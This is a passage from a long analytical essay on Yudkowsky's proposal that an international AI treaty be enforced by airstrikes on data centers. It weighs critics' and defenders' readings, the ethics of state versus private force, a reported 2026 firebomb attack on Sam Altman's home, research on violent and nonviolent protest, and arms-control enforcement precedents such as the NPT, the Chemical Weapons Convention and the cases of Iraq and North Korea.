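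Alioto's argument about the audience was more convincing. A magazine reaches unstable readers as well as policymakers, and he wished that Yudkowsky had saved such language for private meetings with presidents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, also warns that some rhetoric carries more risk than benefit even when it does not call for violence. But he means rhetoric such as calling people "murderers" or "evil," and Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes does not accuse anyone.

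Other readers liked Yudkowsky's frankness and wanted his supporters to share it. One wrote in 2023 that a person whom the police shoot lawfully is just as dead, and that nobody would call the American bombing of Vietnam non-violent. The reader also mentioned Breonna Taylor, whom police in Kentucky killed during a night raid on her home in 2020, and who could not have known who was shooting or why. On this view, anyone who wants a treaty that works supports violence as a last resort and should admit it. The reader was unwilling to ask a government to bomb a data center, and so had not signed any of the open letters. Another participant replied that a call for states to be willing to use violence is still quite different from "a call for violence," because people who hear the short phrase imagine someone bombing data centers unilaterally.

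Yudkowsky's claim about ordinary language is too strong, since people routinely speak of police violence and the violence of war. But the short phrase is misleading. A fair description is that he asked governments to threaten violence against any country that defied a ban, and to carry out the threat if it failed to deter. Someone can accept that description and still think the policy is right.

### What critics and defenders left out

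The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one of the most prominent accusers, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that believers in killer AI want restrictions "all the way up to military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war" and are "already calling for physical violence." He linked to Yudkowsky's TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which supports only part of this. Yudkowsky did ask for a willingness to launch airstrikes, but Andreessen left out the international agreement they would enforce. Yudkowsky did not ask for nuclear war, only for accepting some risk that another country would start one. Andreessen also treated the idea as typical of a whole camp. The writer Alan Jacobs, in his annotations to Andreessen's essay, objected that Yudkowsky is hardly a typical critic of AI.

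On the day of the attack on Altman's home, Andreessen went further, writing that the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence (Religion News Service, *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, 2026). This accusation doesn't follow from the first, because a person can support state force without being responsible for a private crime that he opposes. Even Alioto, who strongly disliked the wording of the TIME essay, said that Yudkowsky was not to blame for what other people did.

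The philosopher Émile Torres described the proposal more accurately in a 2023 Truthdig article, *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, which called it extremism. Torres mentioned the treaty and acknowledged that Yudkowsky wanted only conventional first strikes, but asked what difference that makes if the result is a nuclear war that kills billions. This question is about the consequences of a strike, so no definition of "violence" can answer it.

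Torres also doubted that Yudkowsky believed in the line between lawful and private force. Someone had asked Yudkowsky whether he would have supported bombing the virus laboratory in Wuhan in 2019. Yudkowsky, who put the chance that the laboratory had caused the pandemic at roughly 50 percent, answered that if he could do it secretly, he probably would, and would then throw up a lot. He was imagining a time traveler who already knew about the pandemic, and he added that he could think of better uses for a time machine. Still, a secret bombing by one man is the opposite of predictable force from a known source, and the remark suggests that in 2023 he did not consider private violence wrong in every imaginable case. In notes from that March, he also wrote that not all unlawful force is bad and that one could make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery.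 These remarks do not make the TIME essay an appeal for private attacks.

Yudkowsky's account of the misquotations also needs correcting. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he complains that people invented a quotation in which he proposed "nuking datacenters." He never used those words, but before the TIME essay he had imagined, off the cuff, a world in which the United States and China had signed a treaty that committed both to using nuclear weapons. He later said he had forgotten the remark, withdrew it and apologized for the example.

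Critics of the proposal tend to leave out the treaty, and its defenders tend to leave out that force could be used against countries that never signed it. Shapira, who treated the treaty as the main point and the airstrike as secondary, described the target as a "violator of the international democratically voted on treaty." Alioto rightly corrected him, because Yudkowsky had written about a country that was outside the agreement and had promised nothing. Futurism made the same mistake in 2023 when it described the target as anyone who "violates these future anti-AI sanctions."

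One critic in an online forum objected that an attack on a country that had not signed the treaty "is not a treaty enforcement mechanism." A defender replied that a country that stayed out of the ban on biological weapons and then openly built them could also expect a response, perhaps a military one. Another commenter wanted leading figures in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI, to condemn Yudkowsky for "calling for state-sponsored terrorism in a national magazine." Terrorism usually means attacking civilians, or threatening to, in order to frighten a population or a government. The strike Yudkowsky proposes is meant to destroy machines, and it would succeed even if it frightened nobody. The word would fit if the aim were to kill engineers to frighten others into quitting.

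### Parliament against the king

A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it. The reader argued that when Parliament fought King Charles I in the English Civil War of the 1640s, its force was legitimate because it kept to norms that the Crown was violating, not because it was already part of the state. States can also be unpredictable, for example when prosecutors have wide discretion over whom to charge.

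Other readers discussed the American Revolution. One thought the colonists had declared a new government first and then defended it, which would make their force a state's force. Another replied that the fighting at Lexington and Concord began in April 1775 and the invasion of Quebec that June, both more than a year before the Declaration of Independence. If the colonists' cause was legitimate in 1775, its legitimacy did not come from statehood.

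Almost every armed group claims to be defending norms that the government has broken, and somebody has to decide which claims are true. Asking whether a recognized government ordered the violence is a crude test, but everyone can apply it. One reader suggested a better test, that political violence makes sense only where people lack other ways to change things, such as elections. Parliament and the colonists could at least argue that they had run out of peaceful options, but a person in a democracy who fears AI can still vote, campaign and lobby.

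The reader's point is also a problem for the treaty. If legitimacy comes from following norms, an airstrike isn't legitimate just because a government ordered it. The strike would have to follow rules that others could check, such as a defined standard of evidence and a prior decision by someone other than the attacker, and Article XII includes neither.

### The people under the strike

The strongest objection concerns people in a country that never joined the AI treaty. Suppose a company there runs 5,000 H100 chips in a building on the edge of a city. Twelve technicians and guards work the night shift, and families live across the road. The country's parliament debated the treaty and rejected it, so the company is breaking no local law.

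The government can predict a strike, because its diplomats have read the treaty, and it can avoid one by closing the data center. A night guard there may never have heard of the treaty, and he can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training an AI or, in an example Alioto used, streaming video games. He could quit, but the family across the road would still be in danger. In Yudkowsky's own account, people use the word "violence" for force that they can't predict or avoid. By that standard, the strike would be violence to the guard and the family, even if it was law enforcement to their government.

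The comparison with domestic law fails here. When a company breaks the law at home, the police arrest its managers and a court hears their defense. Police sometimes kill bystanders, but a well-run state treats that as a failure, while a government that orders an airstrike on an occupied building accepts in advance the deaths of bystanders such as cleaners. Sanctions can harm innocent people too, and Yudkowsky admitted in 2023 that they may starve families.

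Families living across the road from a data center had no vote on a strike against it. Yudkowsky has a good reply, which is that nobody agreed to the danger from the data center either, including families as far away as Peru. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he would normally leave a product that endangers only willing customers to them and the company. Cities or countries can regulate a product that harms people nearby, like cigarette smoke, and treaties should cover one that can kill people on the other side of the planet.

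If the danger is real, this reply holds even against people who never joined the treaty, because a person may defend himself without the consent of whoever is threatening him. But this is an argument from self-defense, which a single threatened state could rely on without a treaty. If the argument fails because the danger is too uncertain or too remote, an agreement among other countries can't make it succeed.

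Predictability doesn't distinguish legitimate state force from private violence either. A gang that runs a protection racket tells shopkeepers exactly what to pay, and it would much rather collect the money than burn the shop. The shopkeepers know who the gang is and how to stay safe, but they owe it nothing because it has no right to make the rule. An AI treaty has a far better purpose than a racket, but its defenders have to rely on that purpose, because the clarity of a threat is little evidence of its legitimacy.

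The enforcers could greatly reduce the danger to the guard by warning him to leave. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about H100 speed, a day's notice would let 5,000 of the chips perform about 4 × 10^23 more operations, roughly a seventh of what DeepSeek-V3 needed. Allowing that much extra computation is usually worth it to empty a building. The warning would do much more harm if the owner spent the day copying a nearly finished superintelligence to another site. The draft treaty does not require a warning, since it allows the public statement to come after the bombing.

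### One building and four attackers

The moral difference between state force and private violence is easier to see if we compare different attackers destroying the same building. Suppose first that a man destroys it at night with a truck bomb, killing all twelve people on the shift. He consulted nobody, and the company had no way to learn what would have satisfied him. No one could check his evidence beforehand or order him to stop. If a thousand people shared his beliefs, each might choose a different target. Yudkowsky excludes this case, writing that he meant "absolutely not some guy with a truck bomb."

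Now suppose that one foreign state carries out the same attack with a missile, without warning. Officials have examined the intelligence, a commander could have called off the strike, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible. Voters may remove the leaders who ordered it, and the victims' government can demand compensation. These are improvements, but the same twelve people are dead. The state also judged its own case, and it may have been glad to cripple a competitor's industry. The missile could even be worse than the truck bomb, because a private bombing normally leads to a police investigation, while a foreign government's bombing can lead to war.

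The case changes much more if a treaty's members act together after months of warnings. They have published the rule in advance, offered to inspect the building and set a deadline. They have also accepted the same limits on their own data centers, so they are not simply disarming a rival. Several governments have had to find the evidence convincing. The twelve workers survive if the final warning gives them a day to get out. Article XII guarantees little of this, so a strike it allowed could closely resemble the lone state's missile strike.

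A country that didn't sign the treaty still never accepted the rule used to justify bombing its data center. Shapira conceded part of this point to Alioto. He thought that if only the United States and China signed, and then bombed data centers in France or Russia, they would be dragging sovereign nations along, and he could see the case for calling that excessively violent. A treaty with 150 members would raise less suspicion that two great powers were protecting their lead, but it still couldn't bind a country that hadn't signed.

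A mandate from the UN Security Council under Chapter VII would largely remove this difficulty. Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations, and its members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. The country in the example rejected the AI treaty, but it had accepted the authority of the body that ordered the strike. That consent came from a government, perhaps one that left office decades ago, so it means less for the guard. The country also consented to an unequal system. Only the Council's five permanent members have a veto, though Shapira spoke as if every country in the UN had one. The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI chips, could each block a strike on their own data centers.

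Shapira also asked Alioto to imagine a vote in which every government approved the treaty with the support of 60 percent of its people. No country would then be outside the treaty, so any that built a rogue data center would be violating its own agreement. Alioto would not say whether a strike would be acceptable even then, but he insisted that the 2023 essay would still have been violent rhetoric because Yudkowsky wrote it before any government had agreed to anything. Reformers would find that standard hard to meet, because they have to propose a law, including its penalties, before anyone can vote on it.

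## Whether fear of extinction justifies private attacks

Yudkowsky wants only governments to use force, but some critics think his beliefs lead to terrorism anyway. They ask why anyone who truly expected AI to kill everyone would wait for a treaty. If they are right, the proposal is extremist because of what its premises imply, despite his appeals for calm.

### From extinction to terrorism

Alexander Campbell's essay *The Rational Conclusion* is one statement of this argument. Its premises are that AI will probably kill everyone, that anything that prevents this is justified, and that attacking an AI company or its leaders would help prevent it. Its conclusion is that such attacks are justified.

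This reasoning has a gap, because a single attack would at best make extinction slightly less likely. The argument therefore works only if people may do anything that lowers the risk at all, which is a much more radical claim. One argument for it is that, with eight billion people in danger, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, far more than a firebomb would take. But an attack that raised the chance by the same amount, perhaps by discrediting the people who want a treaty, would cause 8,000 deaths on average. Anyone who reasons this way has to know whether the attack would raise or lower the risk, and an angry person planning a crime is in a poor position to judge that.

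Doubts about the danger do little to defeat the argument. At the 10 percent chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues cite, the expected loss would still be 800 million lives. Some critics instead argue that because the belief that AI threatens extinction could justify violence, the belief must be false. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "deranged," and he is right that the misuse of a belief is not evidence against it. He points out that in 1945 many people feared a nuclear war if every country got the bomb. They did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity, because that would not have stopped the bomb from spreading.

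### Whether an attack would slow AI

Yudkowsky's main reply is that an attack would not help. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he contrasts AI with problems that activists can solve piece by piece. Stopping one coal-fired power plant makes the world slightly cooler a century later. But he argues that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of the people a superintelligence would kill, because everyone would still die, only a little later.

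Yudkowsky expects even the delay to be short, because the AI industry can replace almost anything it loses. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, which he runs, Google would fire and replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, competitors would buy its chips, since they all want more than Nvidia can sell. If a researcher died before making a discovery, someone else would make a different advance a few months later. Yudkowsky concludes that only a rule that applies everywhere can work, and only governments can enforce one.

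This argument is convincing about one attack on one company, but less so if it means that delay is worthless, because a few extra months could matter if governments were close to agreeing on a treaty. One reader of the essay objected that Yudkowsky wrote as if individual violence did not help at all, when he had better grounds for saying it helps less than peaceful action.

The hope of a treaty is also the best reason to think an attack would do harm. A treaty would need the support of voters, legislators and rival governments, and some of them would turn away from a cause they associated with firebombs. Yudkowsky adds that some people who want faster AI development had taunted his side for not being violent, even before the attack on Altman's home. He infers that they expected to benefit from violence. Taunts are weak evidence, since some people enjoy provoking strangers, but his conclusion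 is plausible without them.

His reply also explains how even someone who cares only about results can oppose private attacks and still support an airstrike under a treaty. If governments had shut down every large cluster of AI chips except one, destroying it would remove the danger, at least for a while. A private attack on a data center today would leave all its competitors running.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

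In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) gives the government's account of the attacks on April 10, 2026. At about 3:37 a.m., a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At around 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, where he hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and found incendiary devices, a lighter and a jug of kerosene on him. No injuries were reported.

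Moreno-Gama was also carrying a three-part document. According to Villalobos, he wrote in the first part, "Your Last Warning," that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed the names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction." The third was a letter telling Altman that, if he survived, he should take it as a sign from the divine and redeem himself.

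Fear of extinction was therefore at least part of the stated motive, but the suspect does not seem to have thought that killing one executive would stop AI. He wrote that since he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere in my message." Prosecutors say he asked others to join him. An attack meant to recruit or frighten people could work even if every executive is replaceable, so Yudkowsky's point about replacement does not fully rebut this version of the argument.

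One of Yudkowsky's readers, who did not condone such attacks, similarly suggested that unlawful violence might show the public how serious the danger was, much as a hunger strike does. But people take a hunger strike as a sign of sincerity because the striker suffers the harm himself. When someone throws a firebomb at a family's house, the public may learn only that the attacker is dangerous.

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) says prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. He also faces eight state charges, including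 two of attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty.

The two sides disagree about the accused man's state of mind. An FBI official called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious," according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Courthouse News reports that Judge Kenneth Wine kept him in custody because of the violence and the lengthy planning, but accepted that the man might be seriously mentally ill. In July his public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A person can plan carefully while psychotic, so both accounts may be partly right. A judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19.

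There is little public evidence that any organization was involved, and Villalobos does not mention an activist group. Ward said her client had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger from AI (Associated Press, 2026). One commenter reported secondhand that Pause AI and Stop AI, which both condemned the attack, had earlier rejected his open interest in violence. In June, police were trying to identify a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

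### Research on violent and nonviolent protest

Yudkowsky also argues that violence loses a movement public sympathy, and says statistics show that nonviolent movements succeed more often, but he gives no source. The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works*. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. These were mass campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede, so they are a poor guide to what one man with a firebomb can achieve. Movements may also turn to violence when their chances are already bad, which would make violence look less effective than it is.

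Experiments avoid that last problem because the researchers decide who reads about which kind of protest. Orazani and colleagues combined many such experiments in a 2021 meta-analysis. Participants read news articles about real or invented protests, some violent and some peaceful, and then rated the protesters' cause. Reading about nonviolent protest increased support slightly (d = 0.25), enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Reading about violent protest had no statistically significant effect (d = −0.04, 95 percent confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12).

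The estimated effect of violence on support is close to zero, and the interval includes both a small loss and a small gain. The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. Movements that turn to violence give up the sympathy that peaceful protest would have won them, but it isn't clear that they lose the sympathy they already had. The articles were about protests, but the public may react much worse to an attempt to burn a man's house while he sleeps.

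Critics of this research say it misses how violence works in practice. A participant who reads about an invented riot has no reason to be afraid, whereas a successful violent group can frighten people into giving way or keeping quiet. One commenter also suspected that researchers would hesitate to publish a finding that violent protest works. These criticisms are fair. The experiments measure only opinion, usually soon after reading, so they can't show whether an attack would make a company stop or a legislature act. But fear is unlikely to produce an AI treaty, because frightened executives can hire guards and the governments that would have to sign would not want to appear to give in to terrorists.

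Another reader mentioned the Weathermen, American radicals who bombed government buildings in the 1970s, because some of them later became university professors. But the bombings did not bring about the revolution the group wanted.

### When an attack would work

Several people agreed with Yudkowsky's main reply but found it disturbing, because if the only thing wrong with terrorism is that it fails, he would seem to have no objection to terrorism that succeeds. Some asked him whether attacks would be worth it if they could stop AI. He answered that he had not said they would be, and linked to his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. In that essay he argues that people are very good at convincing themselves that a selfish or cruel act serves the greater good, and that they should therefore keep to certain rules even when breaking them seems right, because the feeling that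 this case is an exception is usually a mistake.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* doesn't lead with morality because, it argues, a moral appeal would persuade only some people, while the point that violence would fail "answers for all." It compares an attacker to a parent who kills puppies because a child has cancer. However sure the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. One reader objected that the comparison doesn't fit people who want to attack Altman. They think he is part of the cause, so they are more like someone who bombs nuclear power plants in the belief that radiation from them causes cancer.

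Yudkowsky may be right about what persuades people, but the complaint is still a good one. Someone who believes abortion is murder might calculate that burning down a clinic would prevent some abortions, so the attack would partly work by their standards. Most opponents of abortion reject such attacks anyway, because they think it is wrong to endanger people's lives. A movement that rejected attacks only because they don't work would have no argument against a member whose plan seemed likely to succeed. Yudkowsky's 2023 remark about secretly bombing the Wuhan laboratory makes people more suspicious on this point.

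His defenders can't just answer that killing is always wrong, because an airstrike on a data center might kill people too. A more moderate principle is that force can be justified when it is necessary, likely to work and proportionate, and no lawful way of averting the harm remains. The attack on Altman's home met none of these conditions. The attacker could have voted, protested or campaigned, and Altman's death would have left OpenAI and its competitors in business.

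A harder case is one where a ban is already in force and an engineer discovers that her employer is secretly running the last large cluster in the world. Destroying it would help, since no competitor could carry on the work. She should still go to the inspectors first, because she may have misunderstood what the machines are doing and they can check. If they ignored her and disaster was hours away, few people would blame her for cutting the power. But this is an ordinary emergency exception, like breaking a neighbor's window to put out a fire. It doesn't justify attacking executives today because of a forecast that experts dispute.

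To conclude that the danger of extinction justifies terrorism, a person therefore also has to think that the end justifies any means and that an attack would do more good than harm. Supporters of the treaty can reject both claims, and Yudkowsky's own theory of why a treaty is necessary gives them a reason to reject the second.

### Other attacks on AI and its infrastructure

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis city-county councilor who had supported a data center project. Investigators reportedly found a note that read "No Data Centers." The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* warns that two incidents do not show that a unified movement exists, and that opponents of AI have very different grievances, including lost jobs, surveillance, and the energy and water that data centers use.

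European groups have done more damage. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) begins its list of recent sabotage with an anarchist cell that set fire to a construction site in November 2025. In early 2026 a group called Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin and left thousands of people without electricity, according to the extremism research network GNET (2026). The same group had sabotaged Tesla in 2024. Many such militants see all modern technology as one huge machine that they must dismantle. MIRI's draft treaty would do little to satisfy them, because it lets people keep using existing AI.

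Online threats are also mostly about data centers, although local officials are often the targets of vitriolic campaigns, as The Soufan Center (2026) found. It reports a researcher's prediction that attackers may turn to such officials as technology executives improve their security, since a councilor has no bodyguards and makes the decision that brings a data center to town. By October 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had published a study of whether anti-AI violence would grow into a lasting terrorist cause, McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*

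Among these attackers, only the suspect in the Altman case is known to have written about human extinction. Tens of thousands of people signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, so if belief in the danger led naturally to terrorism, there should have been many more attacks like that one. Their rarity is some evidence against the critics' argument, though one successful attack could still kill many people.

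### Blame for what listeners do

Andreessen accuses people who preach an AI apocalypse of being responsible for their followers' violence. He could mean that their warnings influenced an attacker, that they should have foreseen an attack, or that they encouraged one. Each claim requires different evidence, and only encouragement would make them anything like accomplices.

Warnings about AI likely had some influence on the suspect, because he wrote about extinction and probably got the idea from other people. GNET cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. That association can't show that warnings about AI cause violence, since people who are already angry or desperate may be drawn to both the fear and the violence. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that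 AI is creating the conditions for political violence by disrupting jobs and institutions, whatever anyone says about it. Experts quoted by Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, also blame AI enthusiasts, because telling people that a disruptive technology is inevitable can make them desperate.

Influence alone is a poor basis for blame. If everyone who spread the idea that AI could cause human extinction shared responsibility for the firebomb attack on Altman's house, Altman would be partly to blame too, because in 2023 he signed a statement that ranked that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

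A more serious concern is that someone who tells millions of people they are all about to die can expect a few of them to be unstable, even without knowing which ones. Critics call this "stochastic terrorism," meaning speech that makes an attack more likely without determining who will attack or when. Yudkowsky accepts that leaders have some duty to ask their followers to behave, but he says no movement can succeed every time because mental illness is so common. He also thinks it would be foolish to let "the whim of any madman" decide what people may say about a danger to everyone.

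He is right that a foreseeable crime can't be a reason to suppress a warning. If a doctor announces that a factory is poisoning the town's water, she can foresee that someone might attack the factory, but the town still needs to know. She has a duty to get her facts right and to tell people what they can lawfully do. She would deserve some blame for an attack if she had published the manager's home address or told the town that no court or election could ever help. By this standard, the treaty proposal is safer than a bare prediction of doom, because it gives frightened people something to campaign for. Yudkowsky's bleakest remarks, such as calling anything short of a ban a consolation prize on the way to death, are harder to defend.

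Encouragement of violence is easier to identify. The document that police found on the suspect called for killing and included addresses. The TIME essay proposed that governments enforce a treaty, which falls well outside the American legal test for incitement. The online taunts are closer to encouragement than the essay is, since the people posting them told those who feared extinction that they would use violence if their fear were sincere. Yudkowsky considers those posters a few bad apples and does not blame everyone who wants faster AI, and his critics should be as fair to the people who warn about AI.

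## How arms-control treaties are enforced

Supporters of an AI treaty often compare it with the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. They argue that those treaties have always been backed by force, so Article XII only puts ordinary practice in writing. Anyone can check this claim against the public treaty texts and decades of government responses to violations.

### From inspection to the Security Council

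The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons while they negotiate toward disarmament. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, uses to check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. In exchange, they may buy and use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

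The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the procedure for dealing with violations, which comes mainly from the IAEA's 1957 statute. Inspectors must report any noncompliance to the agency's director general, who must pass the report to a board of 35 countries. If the board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it must inform all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The board can also tell the country to correct the problem, cut off the agency's technical help and suspend membership privileges, but it cannot order trade sanctions or authorize force.

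The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has to vote both to find a country in noncompliance and to refer it to the UN Security Council, and it can wait months or years between the two. By 2022 it had found only six countries in noncompliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

Chapter VII of the UN Charter gives the Security Council powers that the IAEA lacks. Once the Council decides that a situation threatens international peace, it can order every UN member to impose sanctions. If it thinks sanctions would be inadequate, it can authorize military action. Either decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. The Council has ordered sanctions on Iraq, North Korea and Iran, but it has never expressly authorized force in response to a breach of the NPT.

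UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* has no clause on punishment and gives members no right to attack a country that leaves. Its preamble recalls the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. A member may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, the same test as in MIRI's draft. It must notify both the other members and the Security Council, which gives the Council three months to respond.

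### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the possession of chemical weapons and has its own inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). MIRI used the convention as a model for its draft AI treaty. According to *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, from If Anyone Builds It, the draft borrows the convention's dispute procedure but cuts the deadline for explaining a suspected violation from ten days to five, because digital developments can spread quickly.

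The Chemical Weapons Convention also has an Article XII, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, which is much milder than MIRI's. A member that ignores a request to correct a violation can lose its rights under the treaty. If the violation seriously damages the treaty's purpose, the conference of all members can recommend collective measures "in conformity with international law." In the gravest cases, the conference takes the matter to the UN. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that these collective measures "do not involve the use of force," which remains a matter for the Security Council.

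The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it hard for a violator's allies to protect it from inspection. Its Executive Council normally decides by a two-thirds majority, but stopping a challenge inspection takes three-quarters of the members. The Executive Council in MIRI's proposed AI treaty would begin with two members, each with a veto.

Force has still played a part in dealing with chemical weapons. In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Syria had not joined the convention, and the United States threatened to bomb it. Syria joined within weeks and declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemical weapons and ingredients for destruction. But it had not given up everything, and it used sarin again in 2017. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in response. A year later, after another chemical attack, the United States,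 Britain and France bombed three more sites. Britain called this humanitarian intervention and did not claim that the convention authorized it.

According to Trapp, the Syrian attacks and a 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, split the OPCW's members over whether inspectors should investigate who was responsible. The members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, nearly eight years after Syria joined.

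### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for Article XII is a plan that the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. It never took effect. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. A country that built a bomb, or ran a dangerous nuclear project without a license, would face swift and certain punishment. Baruch told the commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," because the most powerful countries could otherwise use it to block their own punishment.

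The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons before working out controls, and it insisted on keeping its veto. Only the United States had the bomb, and under Baruch's plan it would have disarmed only after the controls were working. Soviet leaders were already building their own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. They also expected to lose most votes without a veto, because the United States had many more allies in the UN. The commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the Council never adopted it.

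Disagreements about inspection and about who should disarm first also contributed to the failure, but some American officials thought the dispute over punishment made agreement even less likely. Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat who had overseen an earlier version of the proposal without punishments, argued that punishing a great power could only mean going to war with it.

Baruch's plan supports MIRI's defenders in one respect, because it shows that a government once proposed a weapons treaty with built-in punishment and no veto. But most of the Security Council would still have had to agree to a punishment, so the plan would not have let one country punish another on its own judgment.

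### Iraq

The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. After an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out, the Council made the ceasefire conditional on disarmament. Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any means of making nuclear weapons, and to let UN inspectors verify this.

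Soon after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a large secret program to enrich uranium for a bomb. The IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years without finding it. That July, the IAEA board found Iraq in noncompliance, and inspectors spent the following years destroying what remained of the program.

Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors and stopped cooperating in the fall of 1998. On December 16 the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, bombing about a hundred military and weapons sites over four days. They argued that Iraq had broken the ceasefire and that earlier UN Security Council resolutions therefore allowed them to attack. Russia, China and France disagreed, and the Council had not voted for the operation.

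The UN had withdrawn its inspectors just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them back in for nearly four years. American officials thought the raids had set back Iraq's missile program by at least a year. But without inspections, governments lost their best source of information about Iraqi weapons, which made it easier to believe that Iraq was rearming. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991.

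Inspections and sanctions had therefore worked, but only after Iraq had lost a war, and the sanctions had badly harmed ordinary Iraqis. Denis Halliday, who ran the UN's relief work there, resigned in 1998 in protest at that harm.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. In March 1993, under pressure to open two more sites, it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA board reported it to the Security Council the next month, and in June North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 the United States drew up plans to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon, but that October the two countries reached a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

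The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. On January 10, 2003, North Korea again announced its withdrawal. It claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice, because the rest of the three-month notice period had already passed in 1993. On February 12, the IAEA board declared North Korea "in further non-compliance", according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), and reported it to the UN Security Council, which imposed no sanctions at the time.

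UN sanctions came only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006. Five days after the test, the Security Council passed Resolution 1718, which banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, missile and nuclear technology, and luxury goods, and froze the assets of people and companies in its weapons programs. The Council acted under the part of Chapter VII of the UN Charter that covers measures short of force. Talks then produced another deal in February 2007, under which North Korea demolished its reactor's cooling tower in June 2008 (Findlay 2015, *Proliferation Alert!*). Within a year, that deal had failed too, and North Korea had tested a second bomb.

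By the end of September 2017, North Korea had tested six nuclear devices, and the UN Security Council had banned most of its exports, including coal and textiles, and capped its oil imports. These sanctions made the nuclear program more expensive but did not end it. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

### Iran

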